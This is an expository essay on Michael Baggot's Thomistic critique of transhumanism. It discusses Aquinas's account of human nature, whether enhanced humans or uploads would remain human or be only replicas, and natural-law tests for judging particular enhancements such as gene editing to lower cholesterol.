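# Michael Baggot's Thomistic critique of transhumanism and its vision of hope

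## Who Baggot is, what transhumanists seek and what he takes from Aquinas

Michael Baggot is a Catholic priest and bioethicist in Rome who writes about transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take humans beyond their present biological limits. He evaluates it using the thought of Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), the Dominican friar whose followers built the philosophical and theological tradition of Thomism. Baggot thinks transhumanists are right to want people to become better, and he accepts some of the technologies they favour. But he thinks they misunderstand what a human being is and therefore hope for the wrong things.

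### Baggot's career and writings

Baggot belongs to the Legionaries of Christ, a Catholic religious order, and is an associate professor of bioethics at the order's university in Rome, the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum. He also teaches theology at the Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas, the Dominican university known as the Angelicum. According to Regina Apostolorum's *Curriculum vitae docenti*, he worked on his doctorate in bioethics there from 2017 to 2021 and won a medal for academic excellence. The subtitle of his thesis, *Transhumanism, Thomism, and True Perfection*, indicates its conclusion that the Oxford transhumanists have both "admirable aspirations" and "lamentable limitations". Baggot calls the worldview of this group of philosophers technocentric, postmodern, secular and liberal.

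In 2022 Baggot was chief editor of *Enhancement Fit for Humanity*, a Routledge collection on emerging technologies. (An enhancement is an intervention that raises a capacity or trait, often beyond what is normal for healthy people.) *A Thomistic Proposal to Move Beyond the Posthuman and Toward Human Perfection* (Baggot, 2022), published the same year in the Spanish journal *Relectiones*, is the fullest statement of his philosophical case. He takes its main argument about human nature from the philosophers John Boyer, Geoffrey Meadows and David Oderberg, and much of its approach to enhancement from Jason Eberl and the priest and biologist Nicanor Austriaco. His own contribution lies largely in how he joins these arguments, and in where he thinks one of his allies did not go far enough.

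Baggot (2024) made the theological half of his case two years later in *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology*, published in the journal *Nova et Vetera*. There he treats transhumanism as a rival account of human destiny that borrows from Christianity. He has since written an essay on technological evolution and divinization and some short pieces for general Catholic readers.

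Baggot has also been working on a book about transhumanism, but it does not seem to have appeared. In March 2024, he wrote in an essay for the Nanovic Institute at the University of Notre Dame that he was finishing it, and his faculty page at the Angelicum described the manuscript as under review. His 2025 curriculum vitae does not list the book. Neither does the Catholic Information Center's *Fr. Michael Baggot*, a biography current in 2026, which names only the edited Routledge volume and a chapter in someone else's collection. For now, readers have to reconstruct his position from articles.

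### What transhumanists seek

*The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) is the closest thing the movement has to an official statement. Its lead author was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Baggot calls the document a catechism and Bostrom the movement's Ratzinger, after the cardinal who oversaw the Catholic catechism and later became Pope Benedict XVI. The FAQ gives the word "transhumanism" two senses. It is a movement whose members hold that people can and should use reason to make human life fundamentally better, above all by ending aging and by increasing people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. It is also the study of what the technologies for doing this would bring, including their dangers. Both senses assume that the human species in its present form is at an early stage of its development.

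Baggot sorts the improvements that transhumanists want into physical, cognitive, mood, moral and lifespan enhancements. In the FAQ, Bostrom writes of people who resist disease, do not age, and have intellects as far above any living genius as humans are above other primates. They would choose their own moods and no longer feel hateful or irritated about petty things. Moral enhancement is less prominent in the FAQ, though Bostrom hopes for drugs or brain interfaces that would strengthen a person's commitment to a loved one. Someone who was enhanced enough would become a posthuman, a being whose basic capacities exceed ours so greatly that it would no longer be clearly human by present standards.

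Bostrom values autonomy highly and wants people to be free to enhance themselves or decline to. He thinks human beings are valuable for their aspirations, experiences and ways of living, not for their shape or the details of their biology, a view a Thomist would dispute.

The philosopher Max More, who helped found an earlier transhumanist organisation, the Extropy Institute, is blunter about human nature. In his 2013 essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he denies that human nature has "any claim on our allegiance". He describes it as one point on an evolutionary pathway and says people may reshape it however they find desirable. He rejects the common charge that transhumanists loathe the body, replying that they think it a marvellous but flawed piece of engineering and would like to choose its form. This is the idea of morphological freedom, the claimed right to modify one's own body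 as one wishes.

Baggot uses "Oxford transhumanists" chiefly to mean Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu. Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Sandberg, a frequent collaborator of his, made morphological freedom central to the ethics of enhancement. Savulescu led the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and has since moved to the National University of Singapore. He is best known for procreative beneficence, the principle that parents should select the child expected to have the best life. Baggot's March 2024 essay described the two centres as still shaping the debate over enhancement, but Bostrom's institute closed the following month.

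Baggot studies the Oxford school of transhumanists rather than Silicon Valley's because he thinks technology investors have bolder visions but rarely engage as deeply with the philosophy. At a conference in Madrid in 2021, he asked Sandberg which system of values should direct the technology. Sandberg cheerfully replied that one could be a Kantian, utilitarian, Nietzschean, conservative or even Thomist transhumanist. Baggot took this as confirmation that the school rests on moral subjectivism, since Sandberg offered no standard for choosing among these options.

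That reads a lot into one reply. A Kantian transhumanist believes that moral requirements bind everyone, whatever they want, and having utilitarian colleagues does not make him a subjectivist. The exchange does show that transhumanists as a movement have no agreed account of the good. More concedes this when he writes that they differ far more over the basis of their values than over metaphysics.

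### What Baggot takes from Aquinas

Baggot thinks he has such an account, and it starts from the definition of a human being that Aquinas shares with Aristotle. A human is a **rational animal**, meaning a living, sensing body with the power of reason. If a cook and her dog both smell smoke, the dog may be alarmed and run, but the cook can work out that she left a pan on the heat, consider what heat does to oil in general, and resolve to be more careful. On this view, her reasoning is different in kind from anything the dog does because it uses universal concepts, though it still begins with her senses. Both parts of the definition matter to Baggot, who complains that transhumanists prize the rationality and undervalue the animality.

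The second idea explains how the halves belong together. In the *Summa Theologiae* (I, q. 76, a. 1), Aquinas argues that **the intellectual soul is the form of the body**, not a separate thing housed in it. A thing's form is whatever makes it the kind of thing it is and enables it to act as it does, in the way that health makes a body healthy. Aquinas reasons that the soul is the body's form because a human being lives, senses, moves and understands by means of it. He adds an argument from experience. If a cook burns her fingers and wonders how to treat them, the same person feels the pain and does the thinking. Nobody can feel a burn without a body, so the body must be part of what she is.

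More, by contrast, reports that most transhumanists are functionalists, who hold that a mind consists in what its states do, so it needs some physical medium but not necessarily a biological one. The dispute over mind uploading, the proposed copying of a person's mental organisation into a computer, starts from this difference. Aquinas's belief that the soul survives death complicates his own account. Thomas Ward's *Transhumanization, Personal Identity, and the Afterlife* starts from that account and has to argue that our bodily nature can be essential to what we are even though we survive the destruction of our bodies.

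In Thomistic terms, a thing's **nature** is what it is, considered as the source of what it characteristically does, and its **telos** is the end or fulfilment towards which that nature is directed. Baggot borrows an illustration from the Thomist philosopher Steven Jensen. We praise a knife for being sharp and a hammer for being heavy because we know what each is for. Jensen applies the same reasoning to the eye. Because eyes are for seeing, short sight would still be a defect even if most people became short-sighted, so an appeal to nature does not rest on what is average.

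The obvious weakness of the illustration is that a knife gets its purpose from its maker, while human beings may not have a purpose in any comparable sense. According to More, evolution produced us without a plan. Baggot thinks a wise Creator did have a plan, but he acknowledges that arguing for this is beyond the scope of his 2022 article. He still maintains that people can learn a good deal through reason, without revelation, about which goods fulfil a human being, and that this is enough to expose the limits of a radical view of autonomy.

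**Natural law** is the set of moral principles that reason finds by considering those goods. The name leads people to think of biological impulses, a mistake Baggot takes care to correct. Hunger inclines us to eat, and food is good for us, but we need reason to decide how much to take when others are at the table. For a more serious example, he cites another Thomist, Stephen Pope, on loyalty to one's group. This natural inclination can grow into a decent patriotism or into xenophobia, and the fact that it evolved does not determine which it becomes.

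Baggot insists that natural law needs the **virtues**, because a person can know what is good without reliably doing it. Virtues are firm dispositions of character that let a person recognise the good readily and pursue it consistently. The four main ones are prudence, justice, fortitude and temperance. Baggot stresses that virtue makes the right action pleasant as well as possible. A temperate man, for example, has trained his appetite so that he wants only one or two slices of cake, while a man who has only self-control refuses the third slice but still longs for it. Baggot also repeats a cautionary tale from his colleague Joseph Tham about the Chinese emperor Qin Shi Huang, who took so many supposed elixirs of life that they poisoned him.

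The last idea is **grace**, God's free help, which in Catholic teaching heals human nature and raises it beyond its own powers. Aquinas illustrates each effect with a comparison (I-II, q. 109, aa. 1–2). A sick man can make some movements by himself, but he needs medicine to move like a healthy one. Water can heat other things, but only once a fire has heated it. In his September 2025 explainer on transhumanism in the National Catholic Register's *CNA Explains*, Baggot draws the social consequence that God offers this elevation to people in every condition, not chiefly to the fit and the clever.

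### A shared aim and three disagreements

Perhaps Baggot's most surprising claim is that Thomists and transhumanists both want human perfection and think of it as something to work towards constantly. Max More would object to the word "perfection". He complains that critics who accuse transhumanists of wanting perfect people confuse endless improvement with a final state, and he coined the term "extropia" for a goal that recedes as one approaches it.

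Baggot replies that pursuing perfection includes making steady progress. Thomists do not expect to reach perfection in this life either. Aquinas reserves absolute perfection for God, and holds that a creature's love is always actually directed to God only in heaven (II-II, q. 184, a. 2). On earth, people can still remove whatever obstructs that love, which takes a lifetime. This reply shows that neither side expects instant perfection, but it leaves open whether they share any goal. Baggot's Thomist measures each step against an ideal set by human nature, whereas More's transhumanist improves himself "by our own standards" and may revise those standards along the way.

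Baggot recognizes that his agreement with the transhumanists is limited. They differ first over what they are trying to perfect. If humans are rational animals, a cleverer and longer-lived human is still a human, and it is a mistake to talk of a posthuman species. Baggot thinks some of the movement's fiercest opponents make the same mistake. Bioconservatives, who oppose most biotechnical enhancement to protect human nature as it is, fear that technology could destroy that nature; he follows Boyer and Meadows in holding that it could not. He also accuses them of treating the present biological norm as sacred and so rejecting improvements that would do people good.

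The disagreement over means is narrower. Transhumanists do not reject education or self-discipline, and More counts psychological methods and the design of institutions as technology in a broad sense. But Baggot thinks transhumanists regard technical advances as the main way to improve humanity and the only way to gain some of the capacities they want. He holds that such advances may assist the growth of character but can never replace it, because a trait that someone else has installed is not a virtue. He has to judge case by case whether an intervention assists that growth or replaces it.

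Baggot and the transhumanists disagree most deeply about the purpose of human life. Drawing on the theologian Brent Waters, Baggot argues that if each person's values set the goal, people have no common standard to appeal to when their projects of self-invention conflict, and the weak are likely to lose. He wants a shared human telos, or purpose, to provide that standard. For Aquinas, however, the highest good that completes a human life is God. Baggot agrees, and he follows Aquinas in including theosis, a share in God's own life that people receive through grace and cannot achieve by their own efforts.

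## Whether technology could make a new species or move a person into a computer

Baggot defines a human being as a rational animal. He concludes from this that people who enhance themselves, however drastically, will still be human, and that nobody will outlive their body by moving into a computer, because the thing in the computer will be a copy.

### Why an enhanced human would still be human

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) asks the reader to imagine life after enhancement. You have just turned 170 and feel stronger than ever. You have invented new art forms, and you listen to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak" (piped background music). You and your friends speak a language that has grown out of English and use it to share thoughts that unenhanced people could not have.

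The philosopher Mark Walker thinks posthumans would form a new genus, the biological rank above a species. He argues by analogy that a chimpanzee sent to the best private school in the world, with years of individual tutoring, would still do worse than an average toddler because of its nature, not because of prejudice. Walker expects posthumans to exceed us in intellect and virtue as we exceed chimpanzees.

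Baggot takes his reply from *Thomas Aquinas*, a 2015 essay by Boyer and Meadows on whether enhancement would create a new species. They accuse Walker of treating a difference in kind as a difference of degree. In their view, a chimp cannot grasp a universal concept or make a logical deduction at all, and if someone rewrote its genome so that it could, it would no longer be a chimp. So if posthumans are to surpass us as we surpass chimps, they need some power other than reason, and Walker has not explained what that would be. Without it, posthumans would be "extremely rational, not above rationality". Composing better music than Mozart's would not qualify as such a power, because people already compose and enjoy music.

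Their argument, which Baggot adopts, has four steps:

1. A new species of animal descended from humans would need a new kind of power, beyond sensation and reason.
2. No such further kind of animal is possible, because every animal either has reason or lacks it.
3. Enhancement only strengthens reason, the senses or the bodily powers that serve them.
4. So an enhanced human is still a rational animal, which is to say a human.

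Boyer and Meadows defend the third step with examples. If doctors altered your genome so that you never caught a cold, they would have improved your existing power to fight infection. If they let you sense electromagnetic fields, you would have a new sense, but reason would still be your highest power. The shape of the body doesn't matter either. Aquinas remarks in his commentary on the *Sentences*, a medieval theology textbook, that if one added "rational" to the definition of an ox, the result would be a human, not an ox. This human would have four legs and eat grass. Boyer and Meadows also point out that people with Down's syndrome are fully human, and ask why improvements should remove someone from the species when impairments do not.

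Bostrom's imaginary language is harder for Baggot to answer than his example of music. Baggot quotes the language passage in a footnote but responds only to the point about music. He could reply that a toddler cannot think about calculus either, but learns to by developing a power she already has. Likewise, posthumans who put their new thoughts into sentences and draw conclusions from them would still be reasoning. This is a fair reply, but it would not cover a form of understanding that used no concepts.

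The second step is the weak one. Every animal either has reason or lacks it, but it does not follow that all the animals with reason belong to one species. Horses and oxen both lack it, and Aquinas counts them as different species. He also qualifies the maxim that a difference of more or less never changes the species (*Summa Theologiae* I, q. 50, a. 4). He accepts it for stronger and weaker degrees of a single form but not for forms of different grades, and he thinks angels differ from one another in grade. A Thomist therefore has to show that an enhanced intellect would be a stronger version of ours, not one of a higher grade. This is easy to believe of a woman who takes a drug to improve her memory, since she is plainly the same woman afterwards, but it is less obvious for a descendant whom engineers designed from scratch.

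### The Glog

Oderberg (2014), in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, tries to show that there can be only one species of rational animal. He invents a creature called Glog and says it is a human being. Glog has three heads full of liquid hydrogen, seventeen sense organs and twelve tentacles around a spherical clay body. It sucks in helium through a glass tube, moves by magnetic levitation, talks in microwave pulses and reproduces by shaking itself into pools that reassemble into similar bodies.

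His reason is that Glog lives as we do in the most important respects. It takes in particular things through its senses, forms concepts from them and combines those concepts into judgements. It has a language, plans its life, wonders about its own death and can tell right from wrong. We might fail to understand its microwave pulses, but that would be a technical problem, and with the right detector we could start a conversation. Oderberg then argues that if even Glog is human, so is any posthuman that engineers on Earth could make from human material, since it would resemble us far more closely than Glog does. To rise above the species, a rational animal would have to become an angel or God, which technology cannot bring about.

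Oderberg concedes that almost every philosopher since John Locke has disagreed with him and accepted Locke's view that a rational parrot would be a person but not a man. The metaphysician E. J. Lowe sided with Locke in his review of Oderberg's earlier book on essences. Oderberg judges an organism's species by its appearance, structure and characteristic function, and Glog is very unlike us in the first two. He places Glog in our species by describing its functions very generally. If he described horses and oxen just as generally, as animals that sense and feed but do not reason, they would look like one species too. So he also needs the claim that reason shapes an animal's whole way of life as nothing else does. This is plausible, but someone who shares Locke's intuition need not accept that it determines the animal's species.

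Biologists have more than twenty competing definitions of a species. Some are based on ancestry, and by that standard Glog does not belong to our species. Oderberg replies that we classify helium by its structure and behaviour, not by when it formed after the Big Bang, and that we should classify organisms the same way.

Baggot does not need to win this argument with the biologists. Plasterer (2025), in *How Should Christians Respond to Transhumanism?*, reports that a questioner at an online panel in May 2025 asked whether a modified human would remain human. Baggot answered that there might be a new biological species but not "a new philosophical species". In his view, natural law would still apply to the new biological species. This concession makes his position easier to defend but leaves him less to dispute. He can grant much of Walker's claim, which is about genomes and descent, and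 deny only that the new creatures would be a new kind of rational being with a different morality.

Not everyone in the movement expects a new species. Oderberg attributes the idea to a minority, and Boyer and Meadows acknowledge that Bostrom thinks someone can become posthuman while remaining human. Baggot repeats Boyer and Meadows's complaint that transhumanists have to persuade people to work for their own extinction. This is a good objection to anyone who hopes a successor species will replace us, but it does not apply to Bostrom, who wants human beings to have more of what he thinks is good for them.

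### Fukuyama's fear and Agar's

Baggot thinks the same reasoning should reassure opponents of enhancement. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama fears that biotechnology will destroy human nature and, with it, the basis of morality and human rights. Boyer and Meadows reply that rights are based on rationality, so enhanced people, who will still be rational, will have the same rights and duties as everyone else. Bostrom (2005), who supports enhancement, responded to Fukuyama by defending a concept of dignity wide enough to include posthumans. He and the Thomists would extend moral protection to many of the same beings, but the Thomists would do so by counting those beings as human.

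This can only partly reassure Fukuyama, because people can do terrible things to one another without changing anybody's species. If a government drugged its citizens into docility, they would still be human, which is a large part of why it would be wrong. Boyer and Meadows accept that people may abuse biotechnology, and they leave aside which means of enhancement are moral.

Humans control the lives of other animals because we think our reason makes us superior, and the bioethicist Nicholas Agar fears that radically enhanced people would have similar grounds for ruling over the unenhanced. Baggot answers that every member of a rational kind has rights, regardless of intelligence. This will not convince someone who thinks moral status rises with mental capacity, and it gives little protection against enhanced people who are mistaken about their status. Baggot's ally Jason Eberl acknowledges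 this second problem, noting how often groups who considered themselves more evolved have denied rights to others. Baggot agrees that philosophical clarity might not prevent the harm.

Oderberg gives the example of Ota Benga, an African man whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited with an orangutan and a parrot in 1906. He still expects ordinary people and their enhanced relatives to recognise one another as members of the same species, but he does not find this reassuring. A war between them would be a civil war, which he thinks is usually nastier than a war against outsiders. He predicts permanent resentment even without violence, because people mind extreme inequality more among their own.

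Glog also makes it harder for Baggot to use human nature as a moral standard. If a ball of clay that breeds by dissolving itself has a human nature, then human nature does not include two sexes, a childhood or any particular organ. A post on the blog What's Wrong with the World (2017) points out that if "rational animal" is the proper definition of man, the next category up is "animal". Being a mammal or a primate is then not part of the definition.

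A Thomist who accepts Glog therefore cannot condemn gills or artificial wombs merely because they depart from the usual human body, though he can still condemn whatever damages reason, free choice or the senses. To forbid more, he might appeal to what is good for our variety of rational animal. Oderberg classes us and Glog as varieties of one species, a little like Great Danes and Chihuahuas, and what is good for one breed may be bad for another. But technology can alter a variety, so the Thomist would need a reason to keep ours as it is.

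### Why Baggot thinks an upload would be a replica

Mind uploading differs from other enhancements because it would preserve a person's reasoning while discarding the animal. Baggot compresses his objection into one sentence of the abstract to his 2024 article: human actions show that a person is intrinsically bodily, so digitalisation would produce replicas of the dead and not immortality. One can reconstruct the reasoning as follows:

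1. What a thing characteristically does shows what it is.
2. What people characteristically do, they do as living bodies.
3. So a living body is part of what a person is, and not a container for her.
4. Uploading would copy the organisation of her mind and leave her body behind.
5. So the upload would be a replica of her.

When a woman recognises her brother's voice on the telephone, she hears it with her ears, her pulse quickens, and even her understanding of what he tells her begins with the sound. After her death, a computer might store everything about how she reacted to him, but Baggot writes in his 2025 explainer for the Catholic News Agency that this would be at best a copy of data about the deceased.

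The second premise needs qualifying, because Baggot distinguishes people from chimpanzees by relying on Aquinas's view that understanding does not intrinsically depend on matter. On that view, the most distinctively human act is not strictly the act of a bodily organ. Baggot can still say, with Aquinas, that human understanding ordinarily needs the body because it works on what the senses provide, but this is weaker than saying that every human act is an act of the body.

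Max More reports that most transhumanists are materialists or functionalists. Materialists believe that minds are wholly physical. Functionalists believe that pain is whatever state results from injury and makes you wince and avoid the cause, so a silicon state that played that whole role would also be pain.

Baggot finds it paradoxical that materialists reduce consciousness to information and expect to move it between machines. Burdett and Leung similarly criticize transhumanists for rejecting the supernatural while treating the world of information as a kind of supernatural realm. But materialism alone does not imply that uploading would work. A materialist may think you are a particular living brain, in which case destroying the brain kills you. Anyone who hopes to survive in a computer must also believe that the right program would have a mind, and that a person goes wherever the pattern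 of her memories and character goes.

### Two Smiths

Mind Matters (2025), a website critical of this pattern view, describes a man called Smith who falls asleep in a laboratory expecting to wake in a better body. A machine copies all his memories, intentions and quirks and downloads them into the new body. If the technician forgets to dispose of the old body, two men wake up, and both remember arriving that morning.

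The man in the old body and the man in the new one cannot both be the man who arrived, because one man cannot be two. If the technician offers to kill the man in the old body on the grounds that Smith has already survived, that man has every reason to refuse. The machine would have done the same thing to the new body if the old one had died on schedule, so it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into Smith.

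A functionalist can reply that her theory explains what it takes to have a mind, and that the copy has one even if it is not Smith's. If she is right, Baggot's phrase "a copy of data" understates what the copy is, since a set of data cannot dread being switched off. She can also argue that identity matters less than we suppose. If someone wakes tomorrow with Smith's memories, affections and plans, perhaps Smith has got most of what he wanted from survival, though this may not console the man in the old body.

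A defender of uploading could also propose a gradual procedure. Schneider and Mandik ask whether humans could survive the total replacement of their nervous systems by prosthetics. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time over several years, there would never be a duplicate of that person. A Thomist might answer that at some point the living body would have died and left a machine in its place, but he would have to say when it died and why the materials matter.

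Baggot draws on Oderberg and on Boyer and Meadows for his claim about species, but they disagree about whether a machine could be human. Boyer and Meadows hold that an uploaded mind would not be human, because its rationality would not be an animal's, and that it would not be the same individual. Oderberg doubts many of the assumptions behind uploading, but says that if an upload were a person, she would need perceptual organs and some sort of body to act with. That body would have the basic features of an animal's, and she would be one of us, just as Glog is. If clay and liquid hydrogen can make an animal, it is not clear why silicon cannot. Baggot's better argument is that the upload would be somebody else, and the two Smiths support this without relying on Aquinas.

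Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, thinks Baggot is right that some transhumanists disdain the body. But Cannon (2024), in *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology*, says that brain emulation, another name for uploading, can be "perfectly consistent with reverence for the body". He does not explain how. One possibility is to reproduce the body along with the brain. Bess, in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, considers this a requirement for any machine meant to receive a human consciousness. He also thinks a single scan would capture a person about as well as a millisecond's recording captures Beethoven's Fifth. An emulation that met these demands would answer the charge of contempt for the body, but would leave open whether it was the same person as the original or only a copy.

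### The soul without a body

Aquinas's own beliefs about death raise a problem for the replica argument. If Socrates is essentially a composite of body and soul, and death separates them, it seems that his soul survives but he does not. Ward considers a Thomist who accepts this and says that Socrates will exist again at the resurrection. Ward objects that asking a dead saint to pray for you would then be futile, because the saint would not exist. It is also unclear why the risen man would be Socrates, since a new bicycle with the old one's handlebars is not the old bicycle. The Thomist could say instead that Socrates was his soul all along, but he would then agree with Descartes that the body is not part of what we are.

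Ward avoids the problem by distinguishing what is essential to a thing from what it cannot exist without. Having two feet is essential to human beings in the sense that it is part of the standard for a healthy human body, but a man who loses a foot still exists. Ward thinks being a composite of body and soul is essential to Socrates in a similar way. Between death and resurrection, Socrates consists of his soul and something else, which Ward suggests is God or a special grace.

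If Ward is right, Baggot cannot reject an upload of Socrates merely because it lacks his body, since Socrates himself will exist without it for a time after death. Baggot has to say that the upload lacks Socrates' soul. A Thomist has grounds for this, because the soul that survives death is the same one that made the body alive, while the machine only copies a pattern. But a functionalist does not believe in such a soul, and to persuade her Baggot would have to defend Aquinas's claim that the intellect does not depend on matter. His 2022 article only states this claim, in one sentence, while explaining how humans differ from chimpanzees.

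## Which enhancements help a person, and who decides

Baggot thinks that enhanced people would still be human, and that human nature can therefore still be the standard for judging what anyone does to them. On his account, an enhancement is good if it helps a person attain the goods that fulfil that nature. He uses this standard to sort helpful technologies from harmful ones, and thinks vulnerable people need it to protect them from those who would design them.

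### What "natural" means

People need eyes that do well what human eyes are for. As Jensen's example of short sight showed, "natural" does not mean "normal" here. Nor is the standard the most powerful eye available, since, he adds, what helps an eagle's eye work well may not help ours.

What biology gives us can still go against our nature. Jensen separates a thing's nature from "mother nature", by which he means all the non-human causes that act on us. A tumour comes from mother nature, but it frustrates the body's own tendency towards health, so doctors should fight it. The bioethicist James Keenan suspects that people confuse these two meanings of "natural" because they no longer say what human beings ought to become, and that they then treat the body's usual condition as a limit. Baggot agrees, and points out that this condition keeps changing.

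To decide whether an enhancement would be good for a person, Baggot needs an account of what makes a human life go well. Perfect recall, for example, would seem to improve a woman's memory, but it might also make it harder for her to forgive an insult because she could never forget it. The purpose of a whole person is harder to state than the purpose of an organ such as the eye.

### Two tests

Ryan Anderson and Christopher Tollefsen (2008) offer such an account in *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law*. They call a good "basic" if it gives people a reason to act that needs no further reason. People take medicine for the sake of their health, but they can want health for its own sake. Their list includes life and health, knowledge, the enjoyment of art, skilled work and play, friendship, marriage and a just society. It also includes harmony among one's feelings, judgements and actions, and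 harmony with whatever transcendent source of meaning there may be.

Baggot, following Eberl, adopts their two tests for an enhancement:

1. **The goods test.** It must give a person a fuller share in a basic good, without intentionally damaging other basic goods or offering a mere illusion of fulfilment.
2. **The agency test.** It must let her attain the good through her own agency, and not put a gene, drug or machine in place of it.

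Anderson and Tollefsen imagine soldiers whose senses have gradually been replaced by navigation implants. The soldiers might coordinate better, but they might no longer enjoy music or painting, and so would have given up a basic good for a merely useful one. By contrast, an aspiring violinist who acquired perfect pitch would not become a good musician through that alone, and would still have to make the music. They would also allow, in principle, larger lungs and a brain implant for making telephone calls. They find it odd to accept a device in the hand but not in the head, though they worry about addiction and isolation.

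The agency test is stricter for some goods than for others. Health and knowledge benefit people no matter how they acquire them. If a student could download expertise in a subject he had never studied, he would know more, though he would have missed the chance to make himself a scholar. Friendship and virtue exist only through people's choices. If a device made two strangers believe they were friends, they would not be friends, because neither would have committed himself to the other.

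### A drug for self-control

Suppose a man drinks too much, and a drug dulls his craving for a few hours. He still has to walk past the bar, and each time it gets a little easier. This drug passes both tests. Suppose instead that an implant locks his arm whenever he reaches for a glass. The implant may be worth having because it benefits his liver, but it makes him no more temperate than a prison cell would. Baggot would say that the drug helps him grow in virtue, while the implant, if offered as a moral improvement, would replace that growth.

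A single injection that permanently removed the craving would be harder to classify. The man would now want what a temperate man wants, without having trained himself to want it. *Transhumanism within the Natural Law* (2024) discusses a similar case from Eberl. An impatient mother can leave the room and count to ten, or take a pill that calms her. Eberl sees some merit in either choice but doubts that the pill would give her a stable change of character.

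The article replies that counting to ten guarantees nothing either, since some people get angrier as they count, and that the mother needs good judgement in both cases. If a treatment let someone form a habit in 14 days instead of 21, it is hard to see why the habit would be less genuine. This argument is convincing for treatments that speed up practice, but less so for an injection that makes practice unnecessary.

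Some of Aquinas's views help Baggot's critics. Aquinas thinks some people have a bodily constitution that inclines them towards courage or temperance (I-II, q. 63, a. 1), and a drug might give other people the same inclination. He also believes that God infuses some virtues directly, so he cannot hold that every virtue comes from practice. He says God does this without any action on our part but not without our consent (I-II, q. 55, a. 4), and the man who asks for the injection also consents.

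A Thomist can answer that only God can move the will from within. A drug acts on the body, so it may reduce an appetite, but it cannot supply the love of the good that leads a temperate man to restrain himself. On this view, the injection could still be excellent, provided nobody mistook its effect for a virtue. Baggot similarly writes in his National Catholic Register explainer that safe biotechnologies can contribute to a good life but "cannot ensure moral or spiritual growth". Anderson and Tollefsen are less permissive. They consider research into installing character traits morally misguided, but make an exception for traits that result from a pathology, as the drinker's craving may.

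### The cholesterol case

Baggot takes his main example of an enhancement worth having from Austriaco. LDL, the "bad" cholesterol that contributes to heart disease, normally ranges from 70 to 130 mg/dL. Austriaco argues that a level of about 50 would probably protect people better. Lowering a healthy man's level from 100 to 50 would take him below the normal range for the species, but Austriaco calls this a therapeutic enhancement because it would aim to prevent illness. Medicine protects health as well as restoring it, which is why healthy people accept the discomfort of a flu vaccine.

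Many Americans already take statins to lower their LDL. Austriaco would let doctors edit genes for the same kind of purpose. They might target PCSK9, which affects LDL levels, or copy a mutation of the gene CCR5 that makes people resistant to HIV. He sets several conditions:

- The change must preserve or protect health.
- Its benefits must justify its burdens, without grave risks to patients or their offspring.
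- It must be available as widely as possible, so that the rich do not gain an unfair advantage.
- If children would inherit the change, doctors must be morally certain that the edited person will be safe, and they must respect the dignity of the conjugal act.

The requirement about the conjugal act would rule out editing an embryo in a laboratory dish, the obvious way to make a heritable change, because Catholic teaching rejects in vitro fertilisation. Some Catholic ethicists would not allow heritable changes at all. John DiCamillo of the National Catholic Bioethics Center, whose comments Catholic Online carried, accepts gene editing if it directly treats a particular patient and the changes are limited to that patient.

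Doctors have since begun to edit genes to lower cholesterol, though only in people who are ill. According to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*, the Cleveland Clinic ran a first trial of a single-infusion treatment called CTX310 between June 2024 and August 2025. The 15 participants had severe lipid disorders that standard treatments had not controlled. The infusion was therapy for them but would be an enhancement for a healthy man with an LDL of 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* gives a similar example of ankle surgery, which treats an injured cyclist but may give a healthy one a competitive advantage. It adds that therapy and enhancement remain distinct even when the same intervention can be used for both.

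Baggot doesn't deny the distinction between therapy and enhancement, but he denies that we can use it to decide what is right. Jensen approves of glasses and of surgery for a cleft palate but distrusts anything that would give a healthy person the sight of an eagle. Baggot objects that this would rule out some enhancements that do people good. He similarly complains that the US President's Council on Bioethics, in its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003), recognised the limits of the distinction but offered no better criterion.

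The criticism of Jensen may be a little unfair. He could count lowering LDL as preventive medicine because it protects the heart's existing function, as a vaccine protects the lungs. He and Baggot would then disagree only about what to call it. They might still disagree about the eagle's sight, but Austriaco's category does not cover that either, because neither sharper sight nor perfect pitch protects anyone's health. To approve of such enhancements, Baggot has to rely on Anderson and Tollefsen's tests, which do not require an enhancement to be therapeutic.

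### The freedom to modify oneself

Sandberg thinks people should choose which enhancements to make to their own bodies. In his Nanovic Institute essay, Baggot writes that Sandberg fears governments will stop people from living by their own values. Baggot also opposes totalitarian control. But Sandberg's answer in Madrid that even a Thomist could be a transhumanist made Baggot doubt that commissions regulating gene editing and brain implants will make good decisions without an agreed standard.

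Sandberg could reply that morphological freedom is a rule about when to leave other people alone, not a theory of how to live. The Catholic Church has defended a civil right to religious freedom since 1965 without supposing that all religions are equally true. A Thomist could defend morphological freedom in the same way, since people and the officials who would overrule them are both often wrong about what is good for people. Sandberg's answer also accurately described the movement, which includes believers such as Cannon.

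The journalist Ronald Bailey (2011), in *The Case for Enhancing People*, expects people to choose enhancements they believe will help them or their children flourish. He acknowledges that they may misjudge the benefit or that the treatment may fail. One can add that when people make different choices, others can learn from the results, which is harder when a commission chooses for everyone.

This is a good case for letting adults make their own decisions, but it does not settle whether a woman who is free to take a drug should take it. Baggot's tests might help her decide, and she could use them as advice without wanting the state to enforce them.

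### When the strong choose for the weak

Baggot is more worried about people who do not choose. Regina Apostolorum's *Prof. Fr. Michael Baggot, LC, at the Thomistic Institute* includes the abstract of his paper on transhumanism's "technocratic paradigm". He says people with a technocratic mentality see the world as meaningless raw matter on which to impose their goals, and feel obliged to overcome any limit they have the technology to overcome. He thinks this mentality is already common, so transhumanists are only following it to its logical conclusion. He expects the weak to lose out when there is no common standard, because those who have the technology will impose their idea of a good life on everyone else.

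Bailey relies instead on existing political institutions, which he thinks will let enhanced and unenhanced people live together in peace. Baggot can ask what justifies those institutions, but a liberal has answers, such as everyone's interest in not being dominated.

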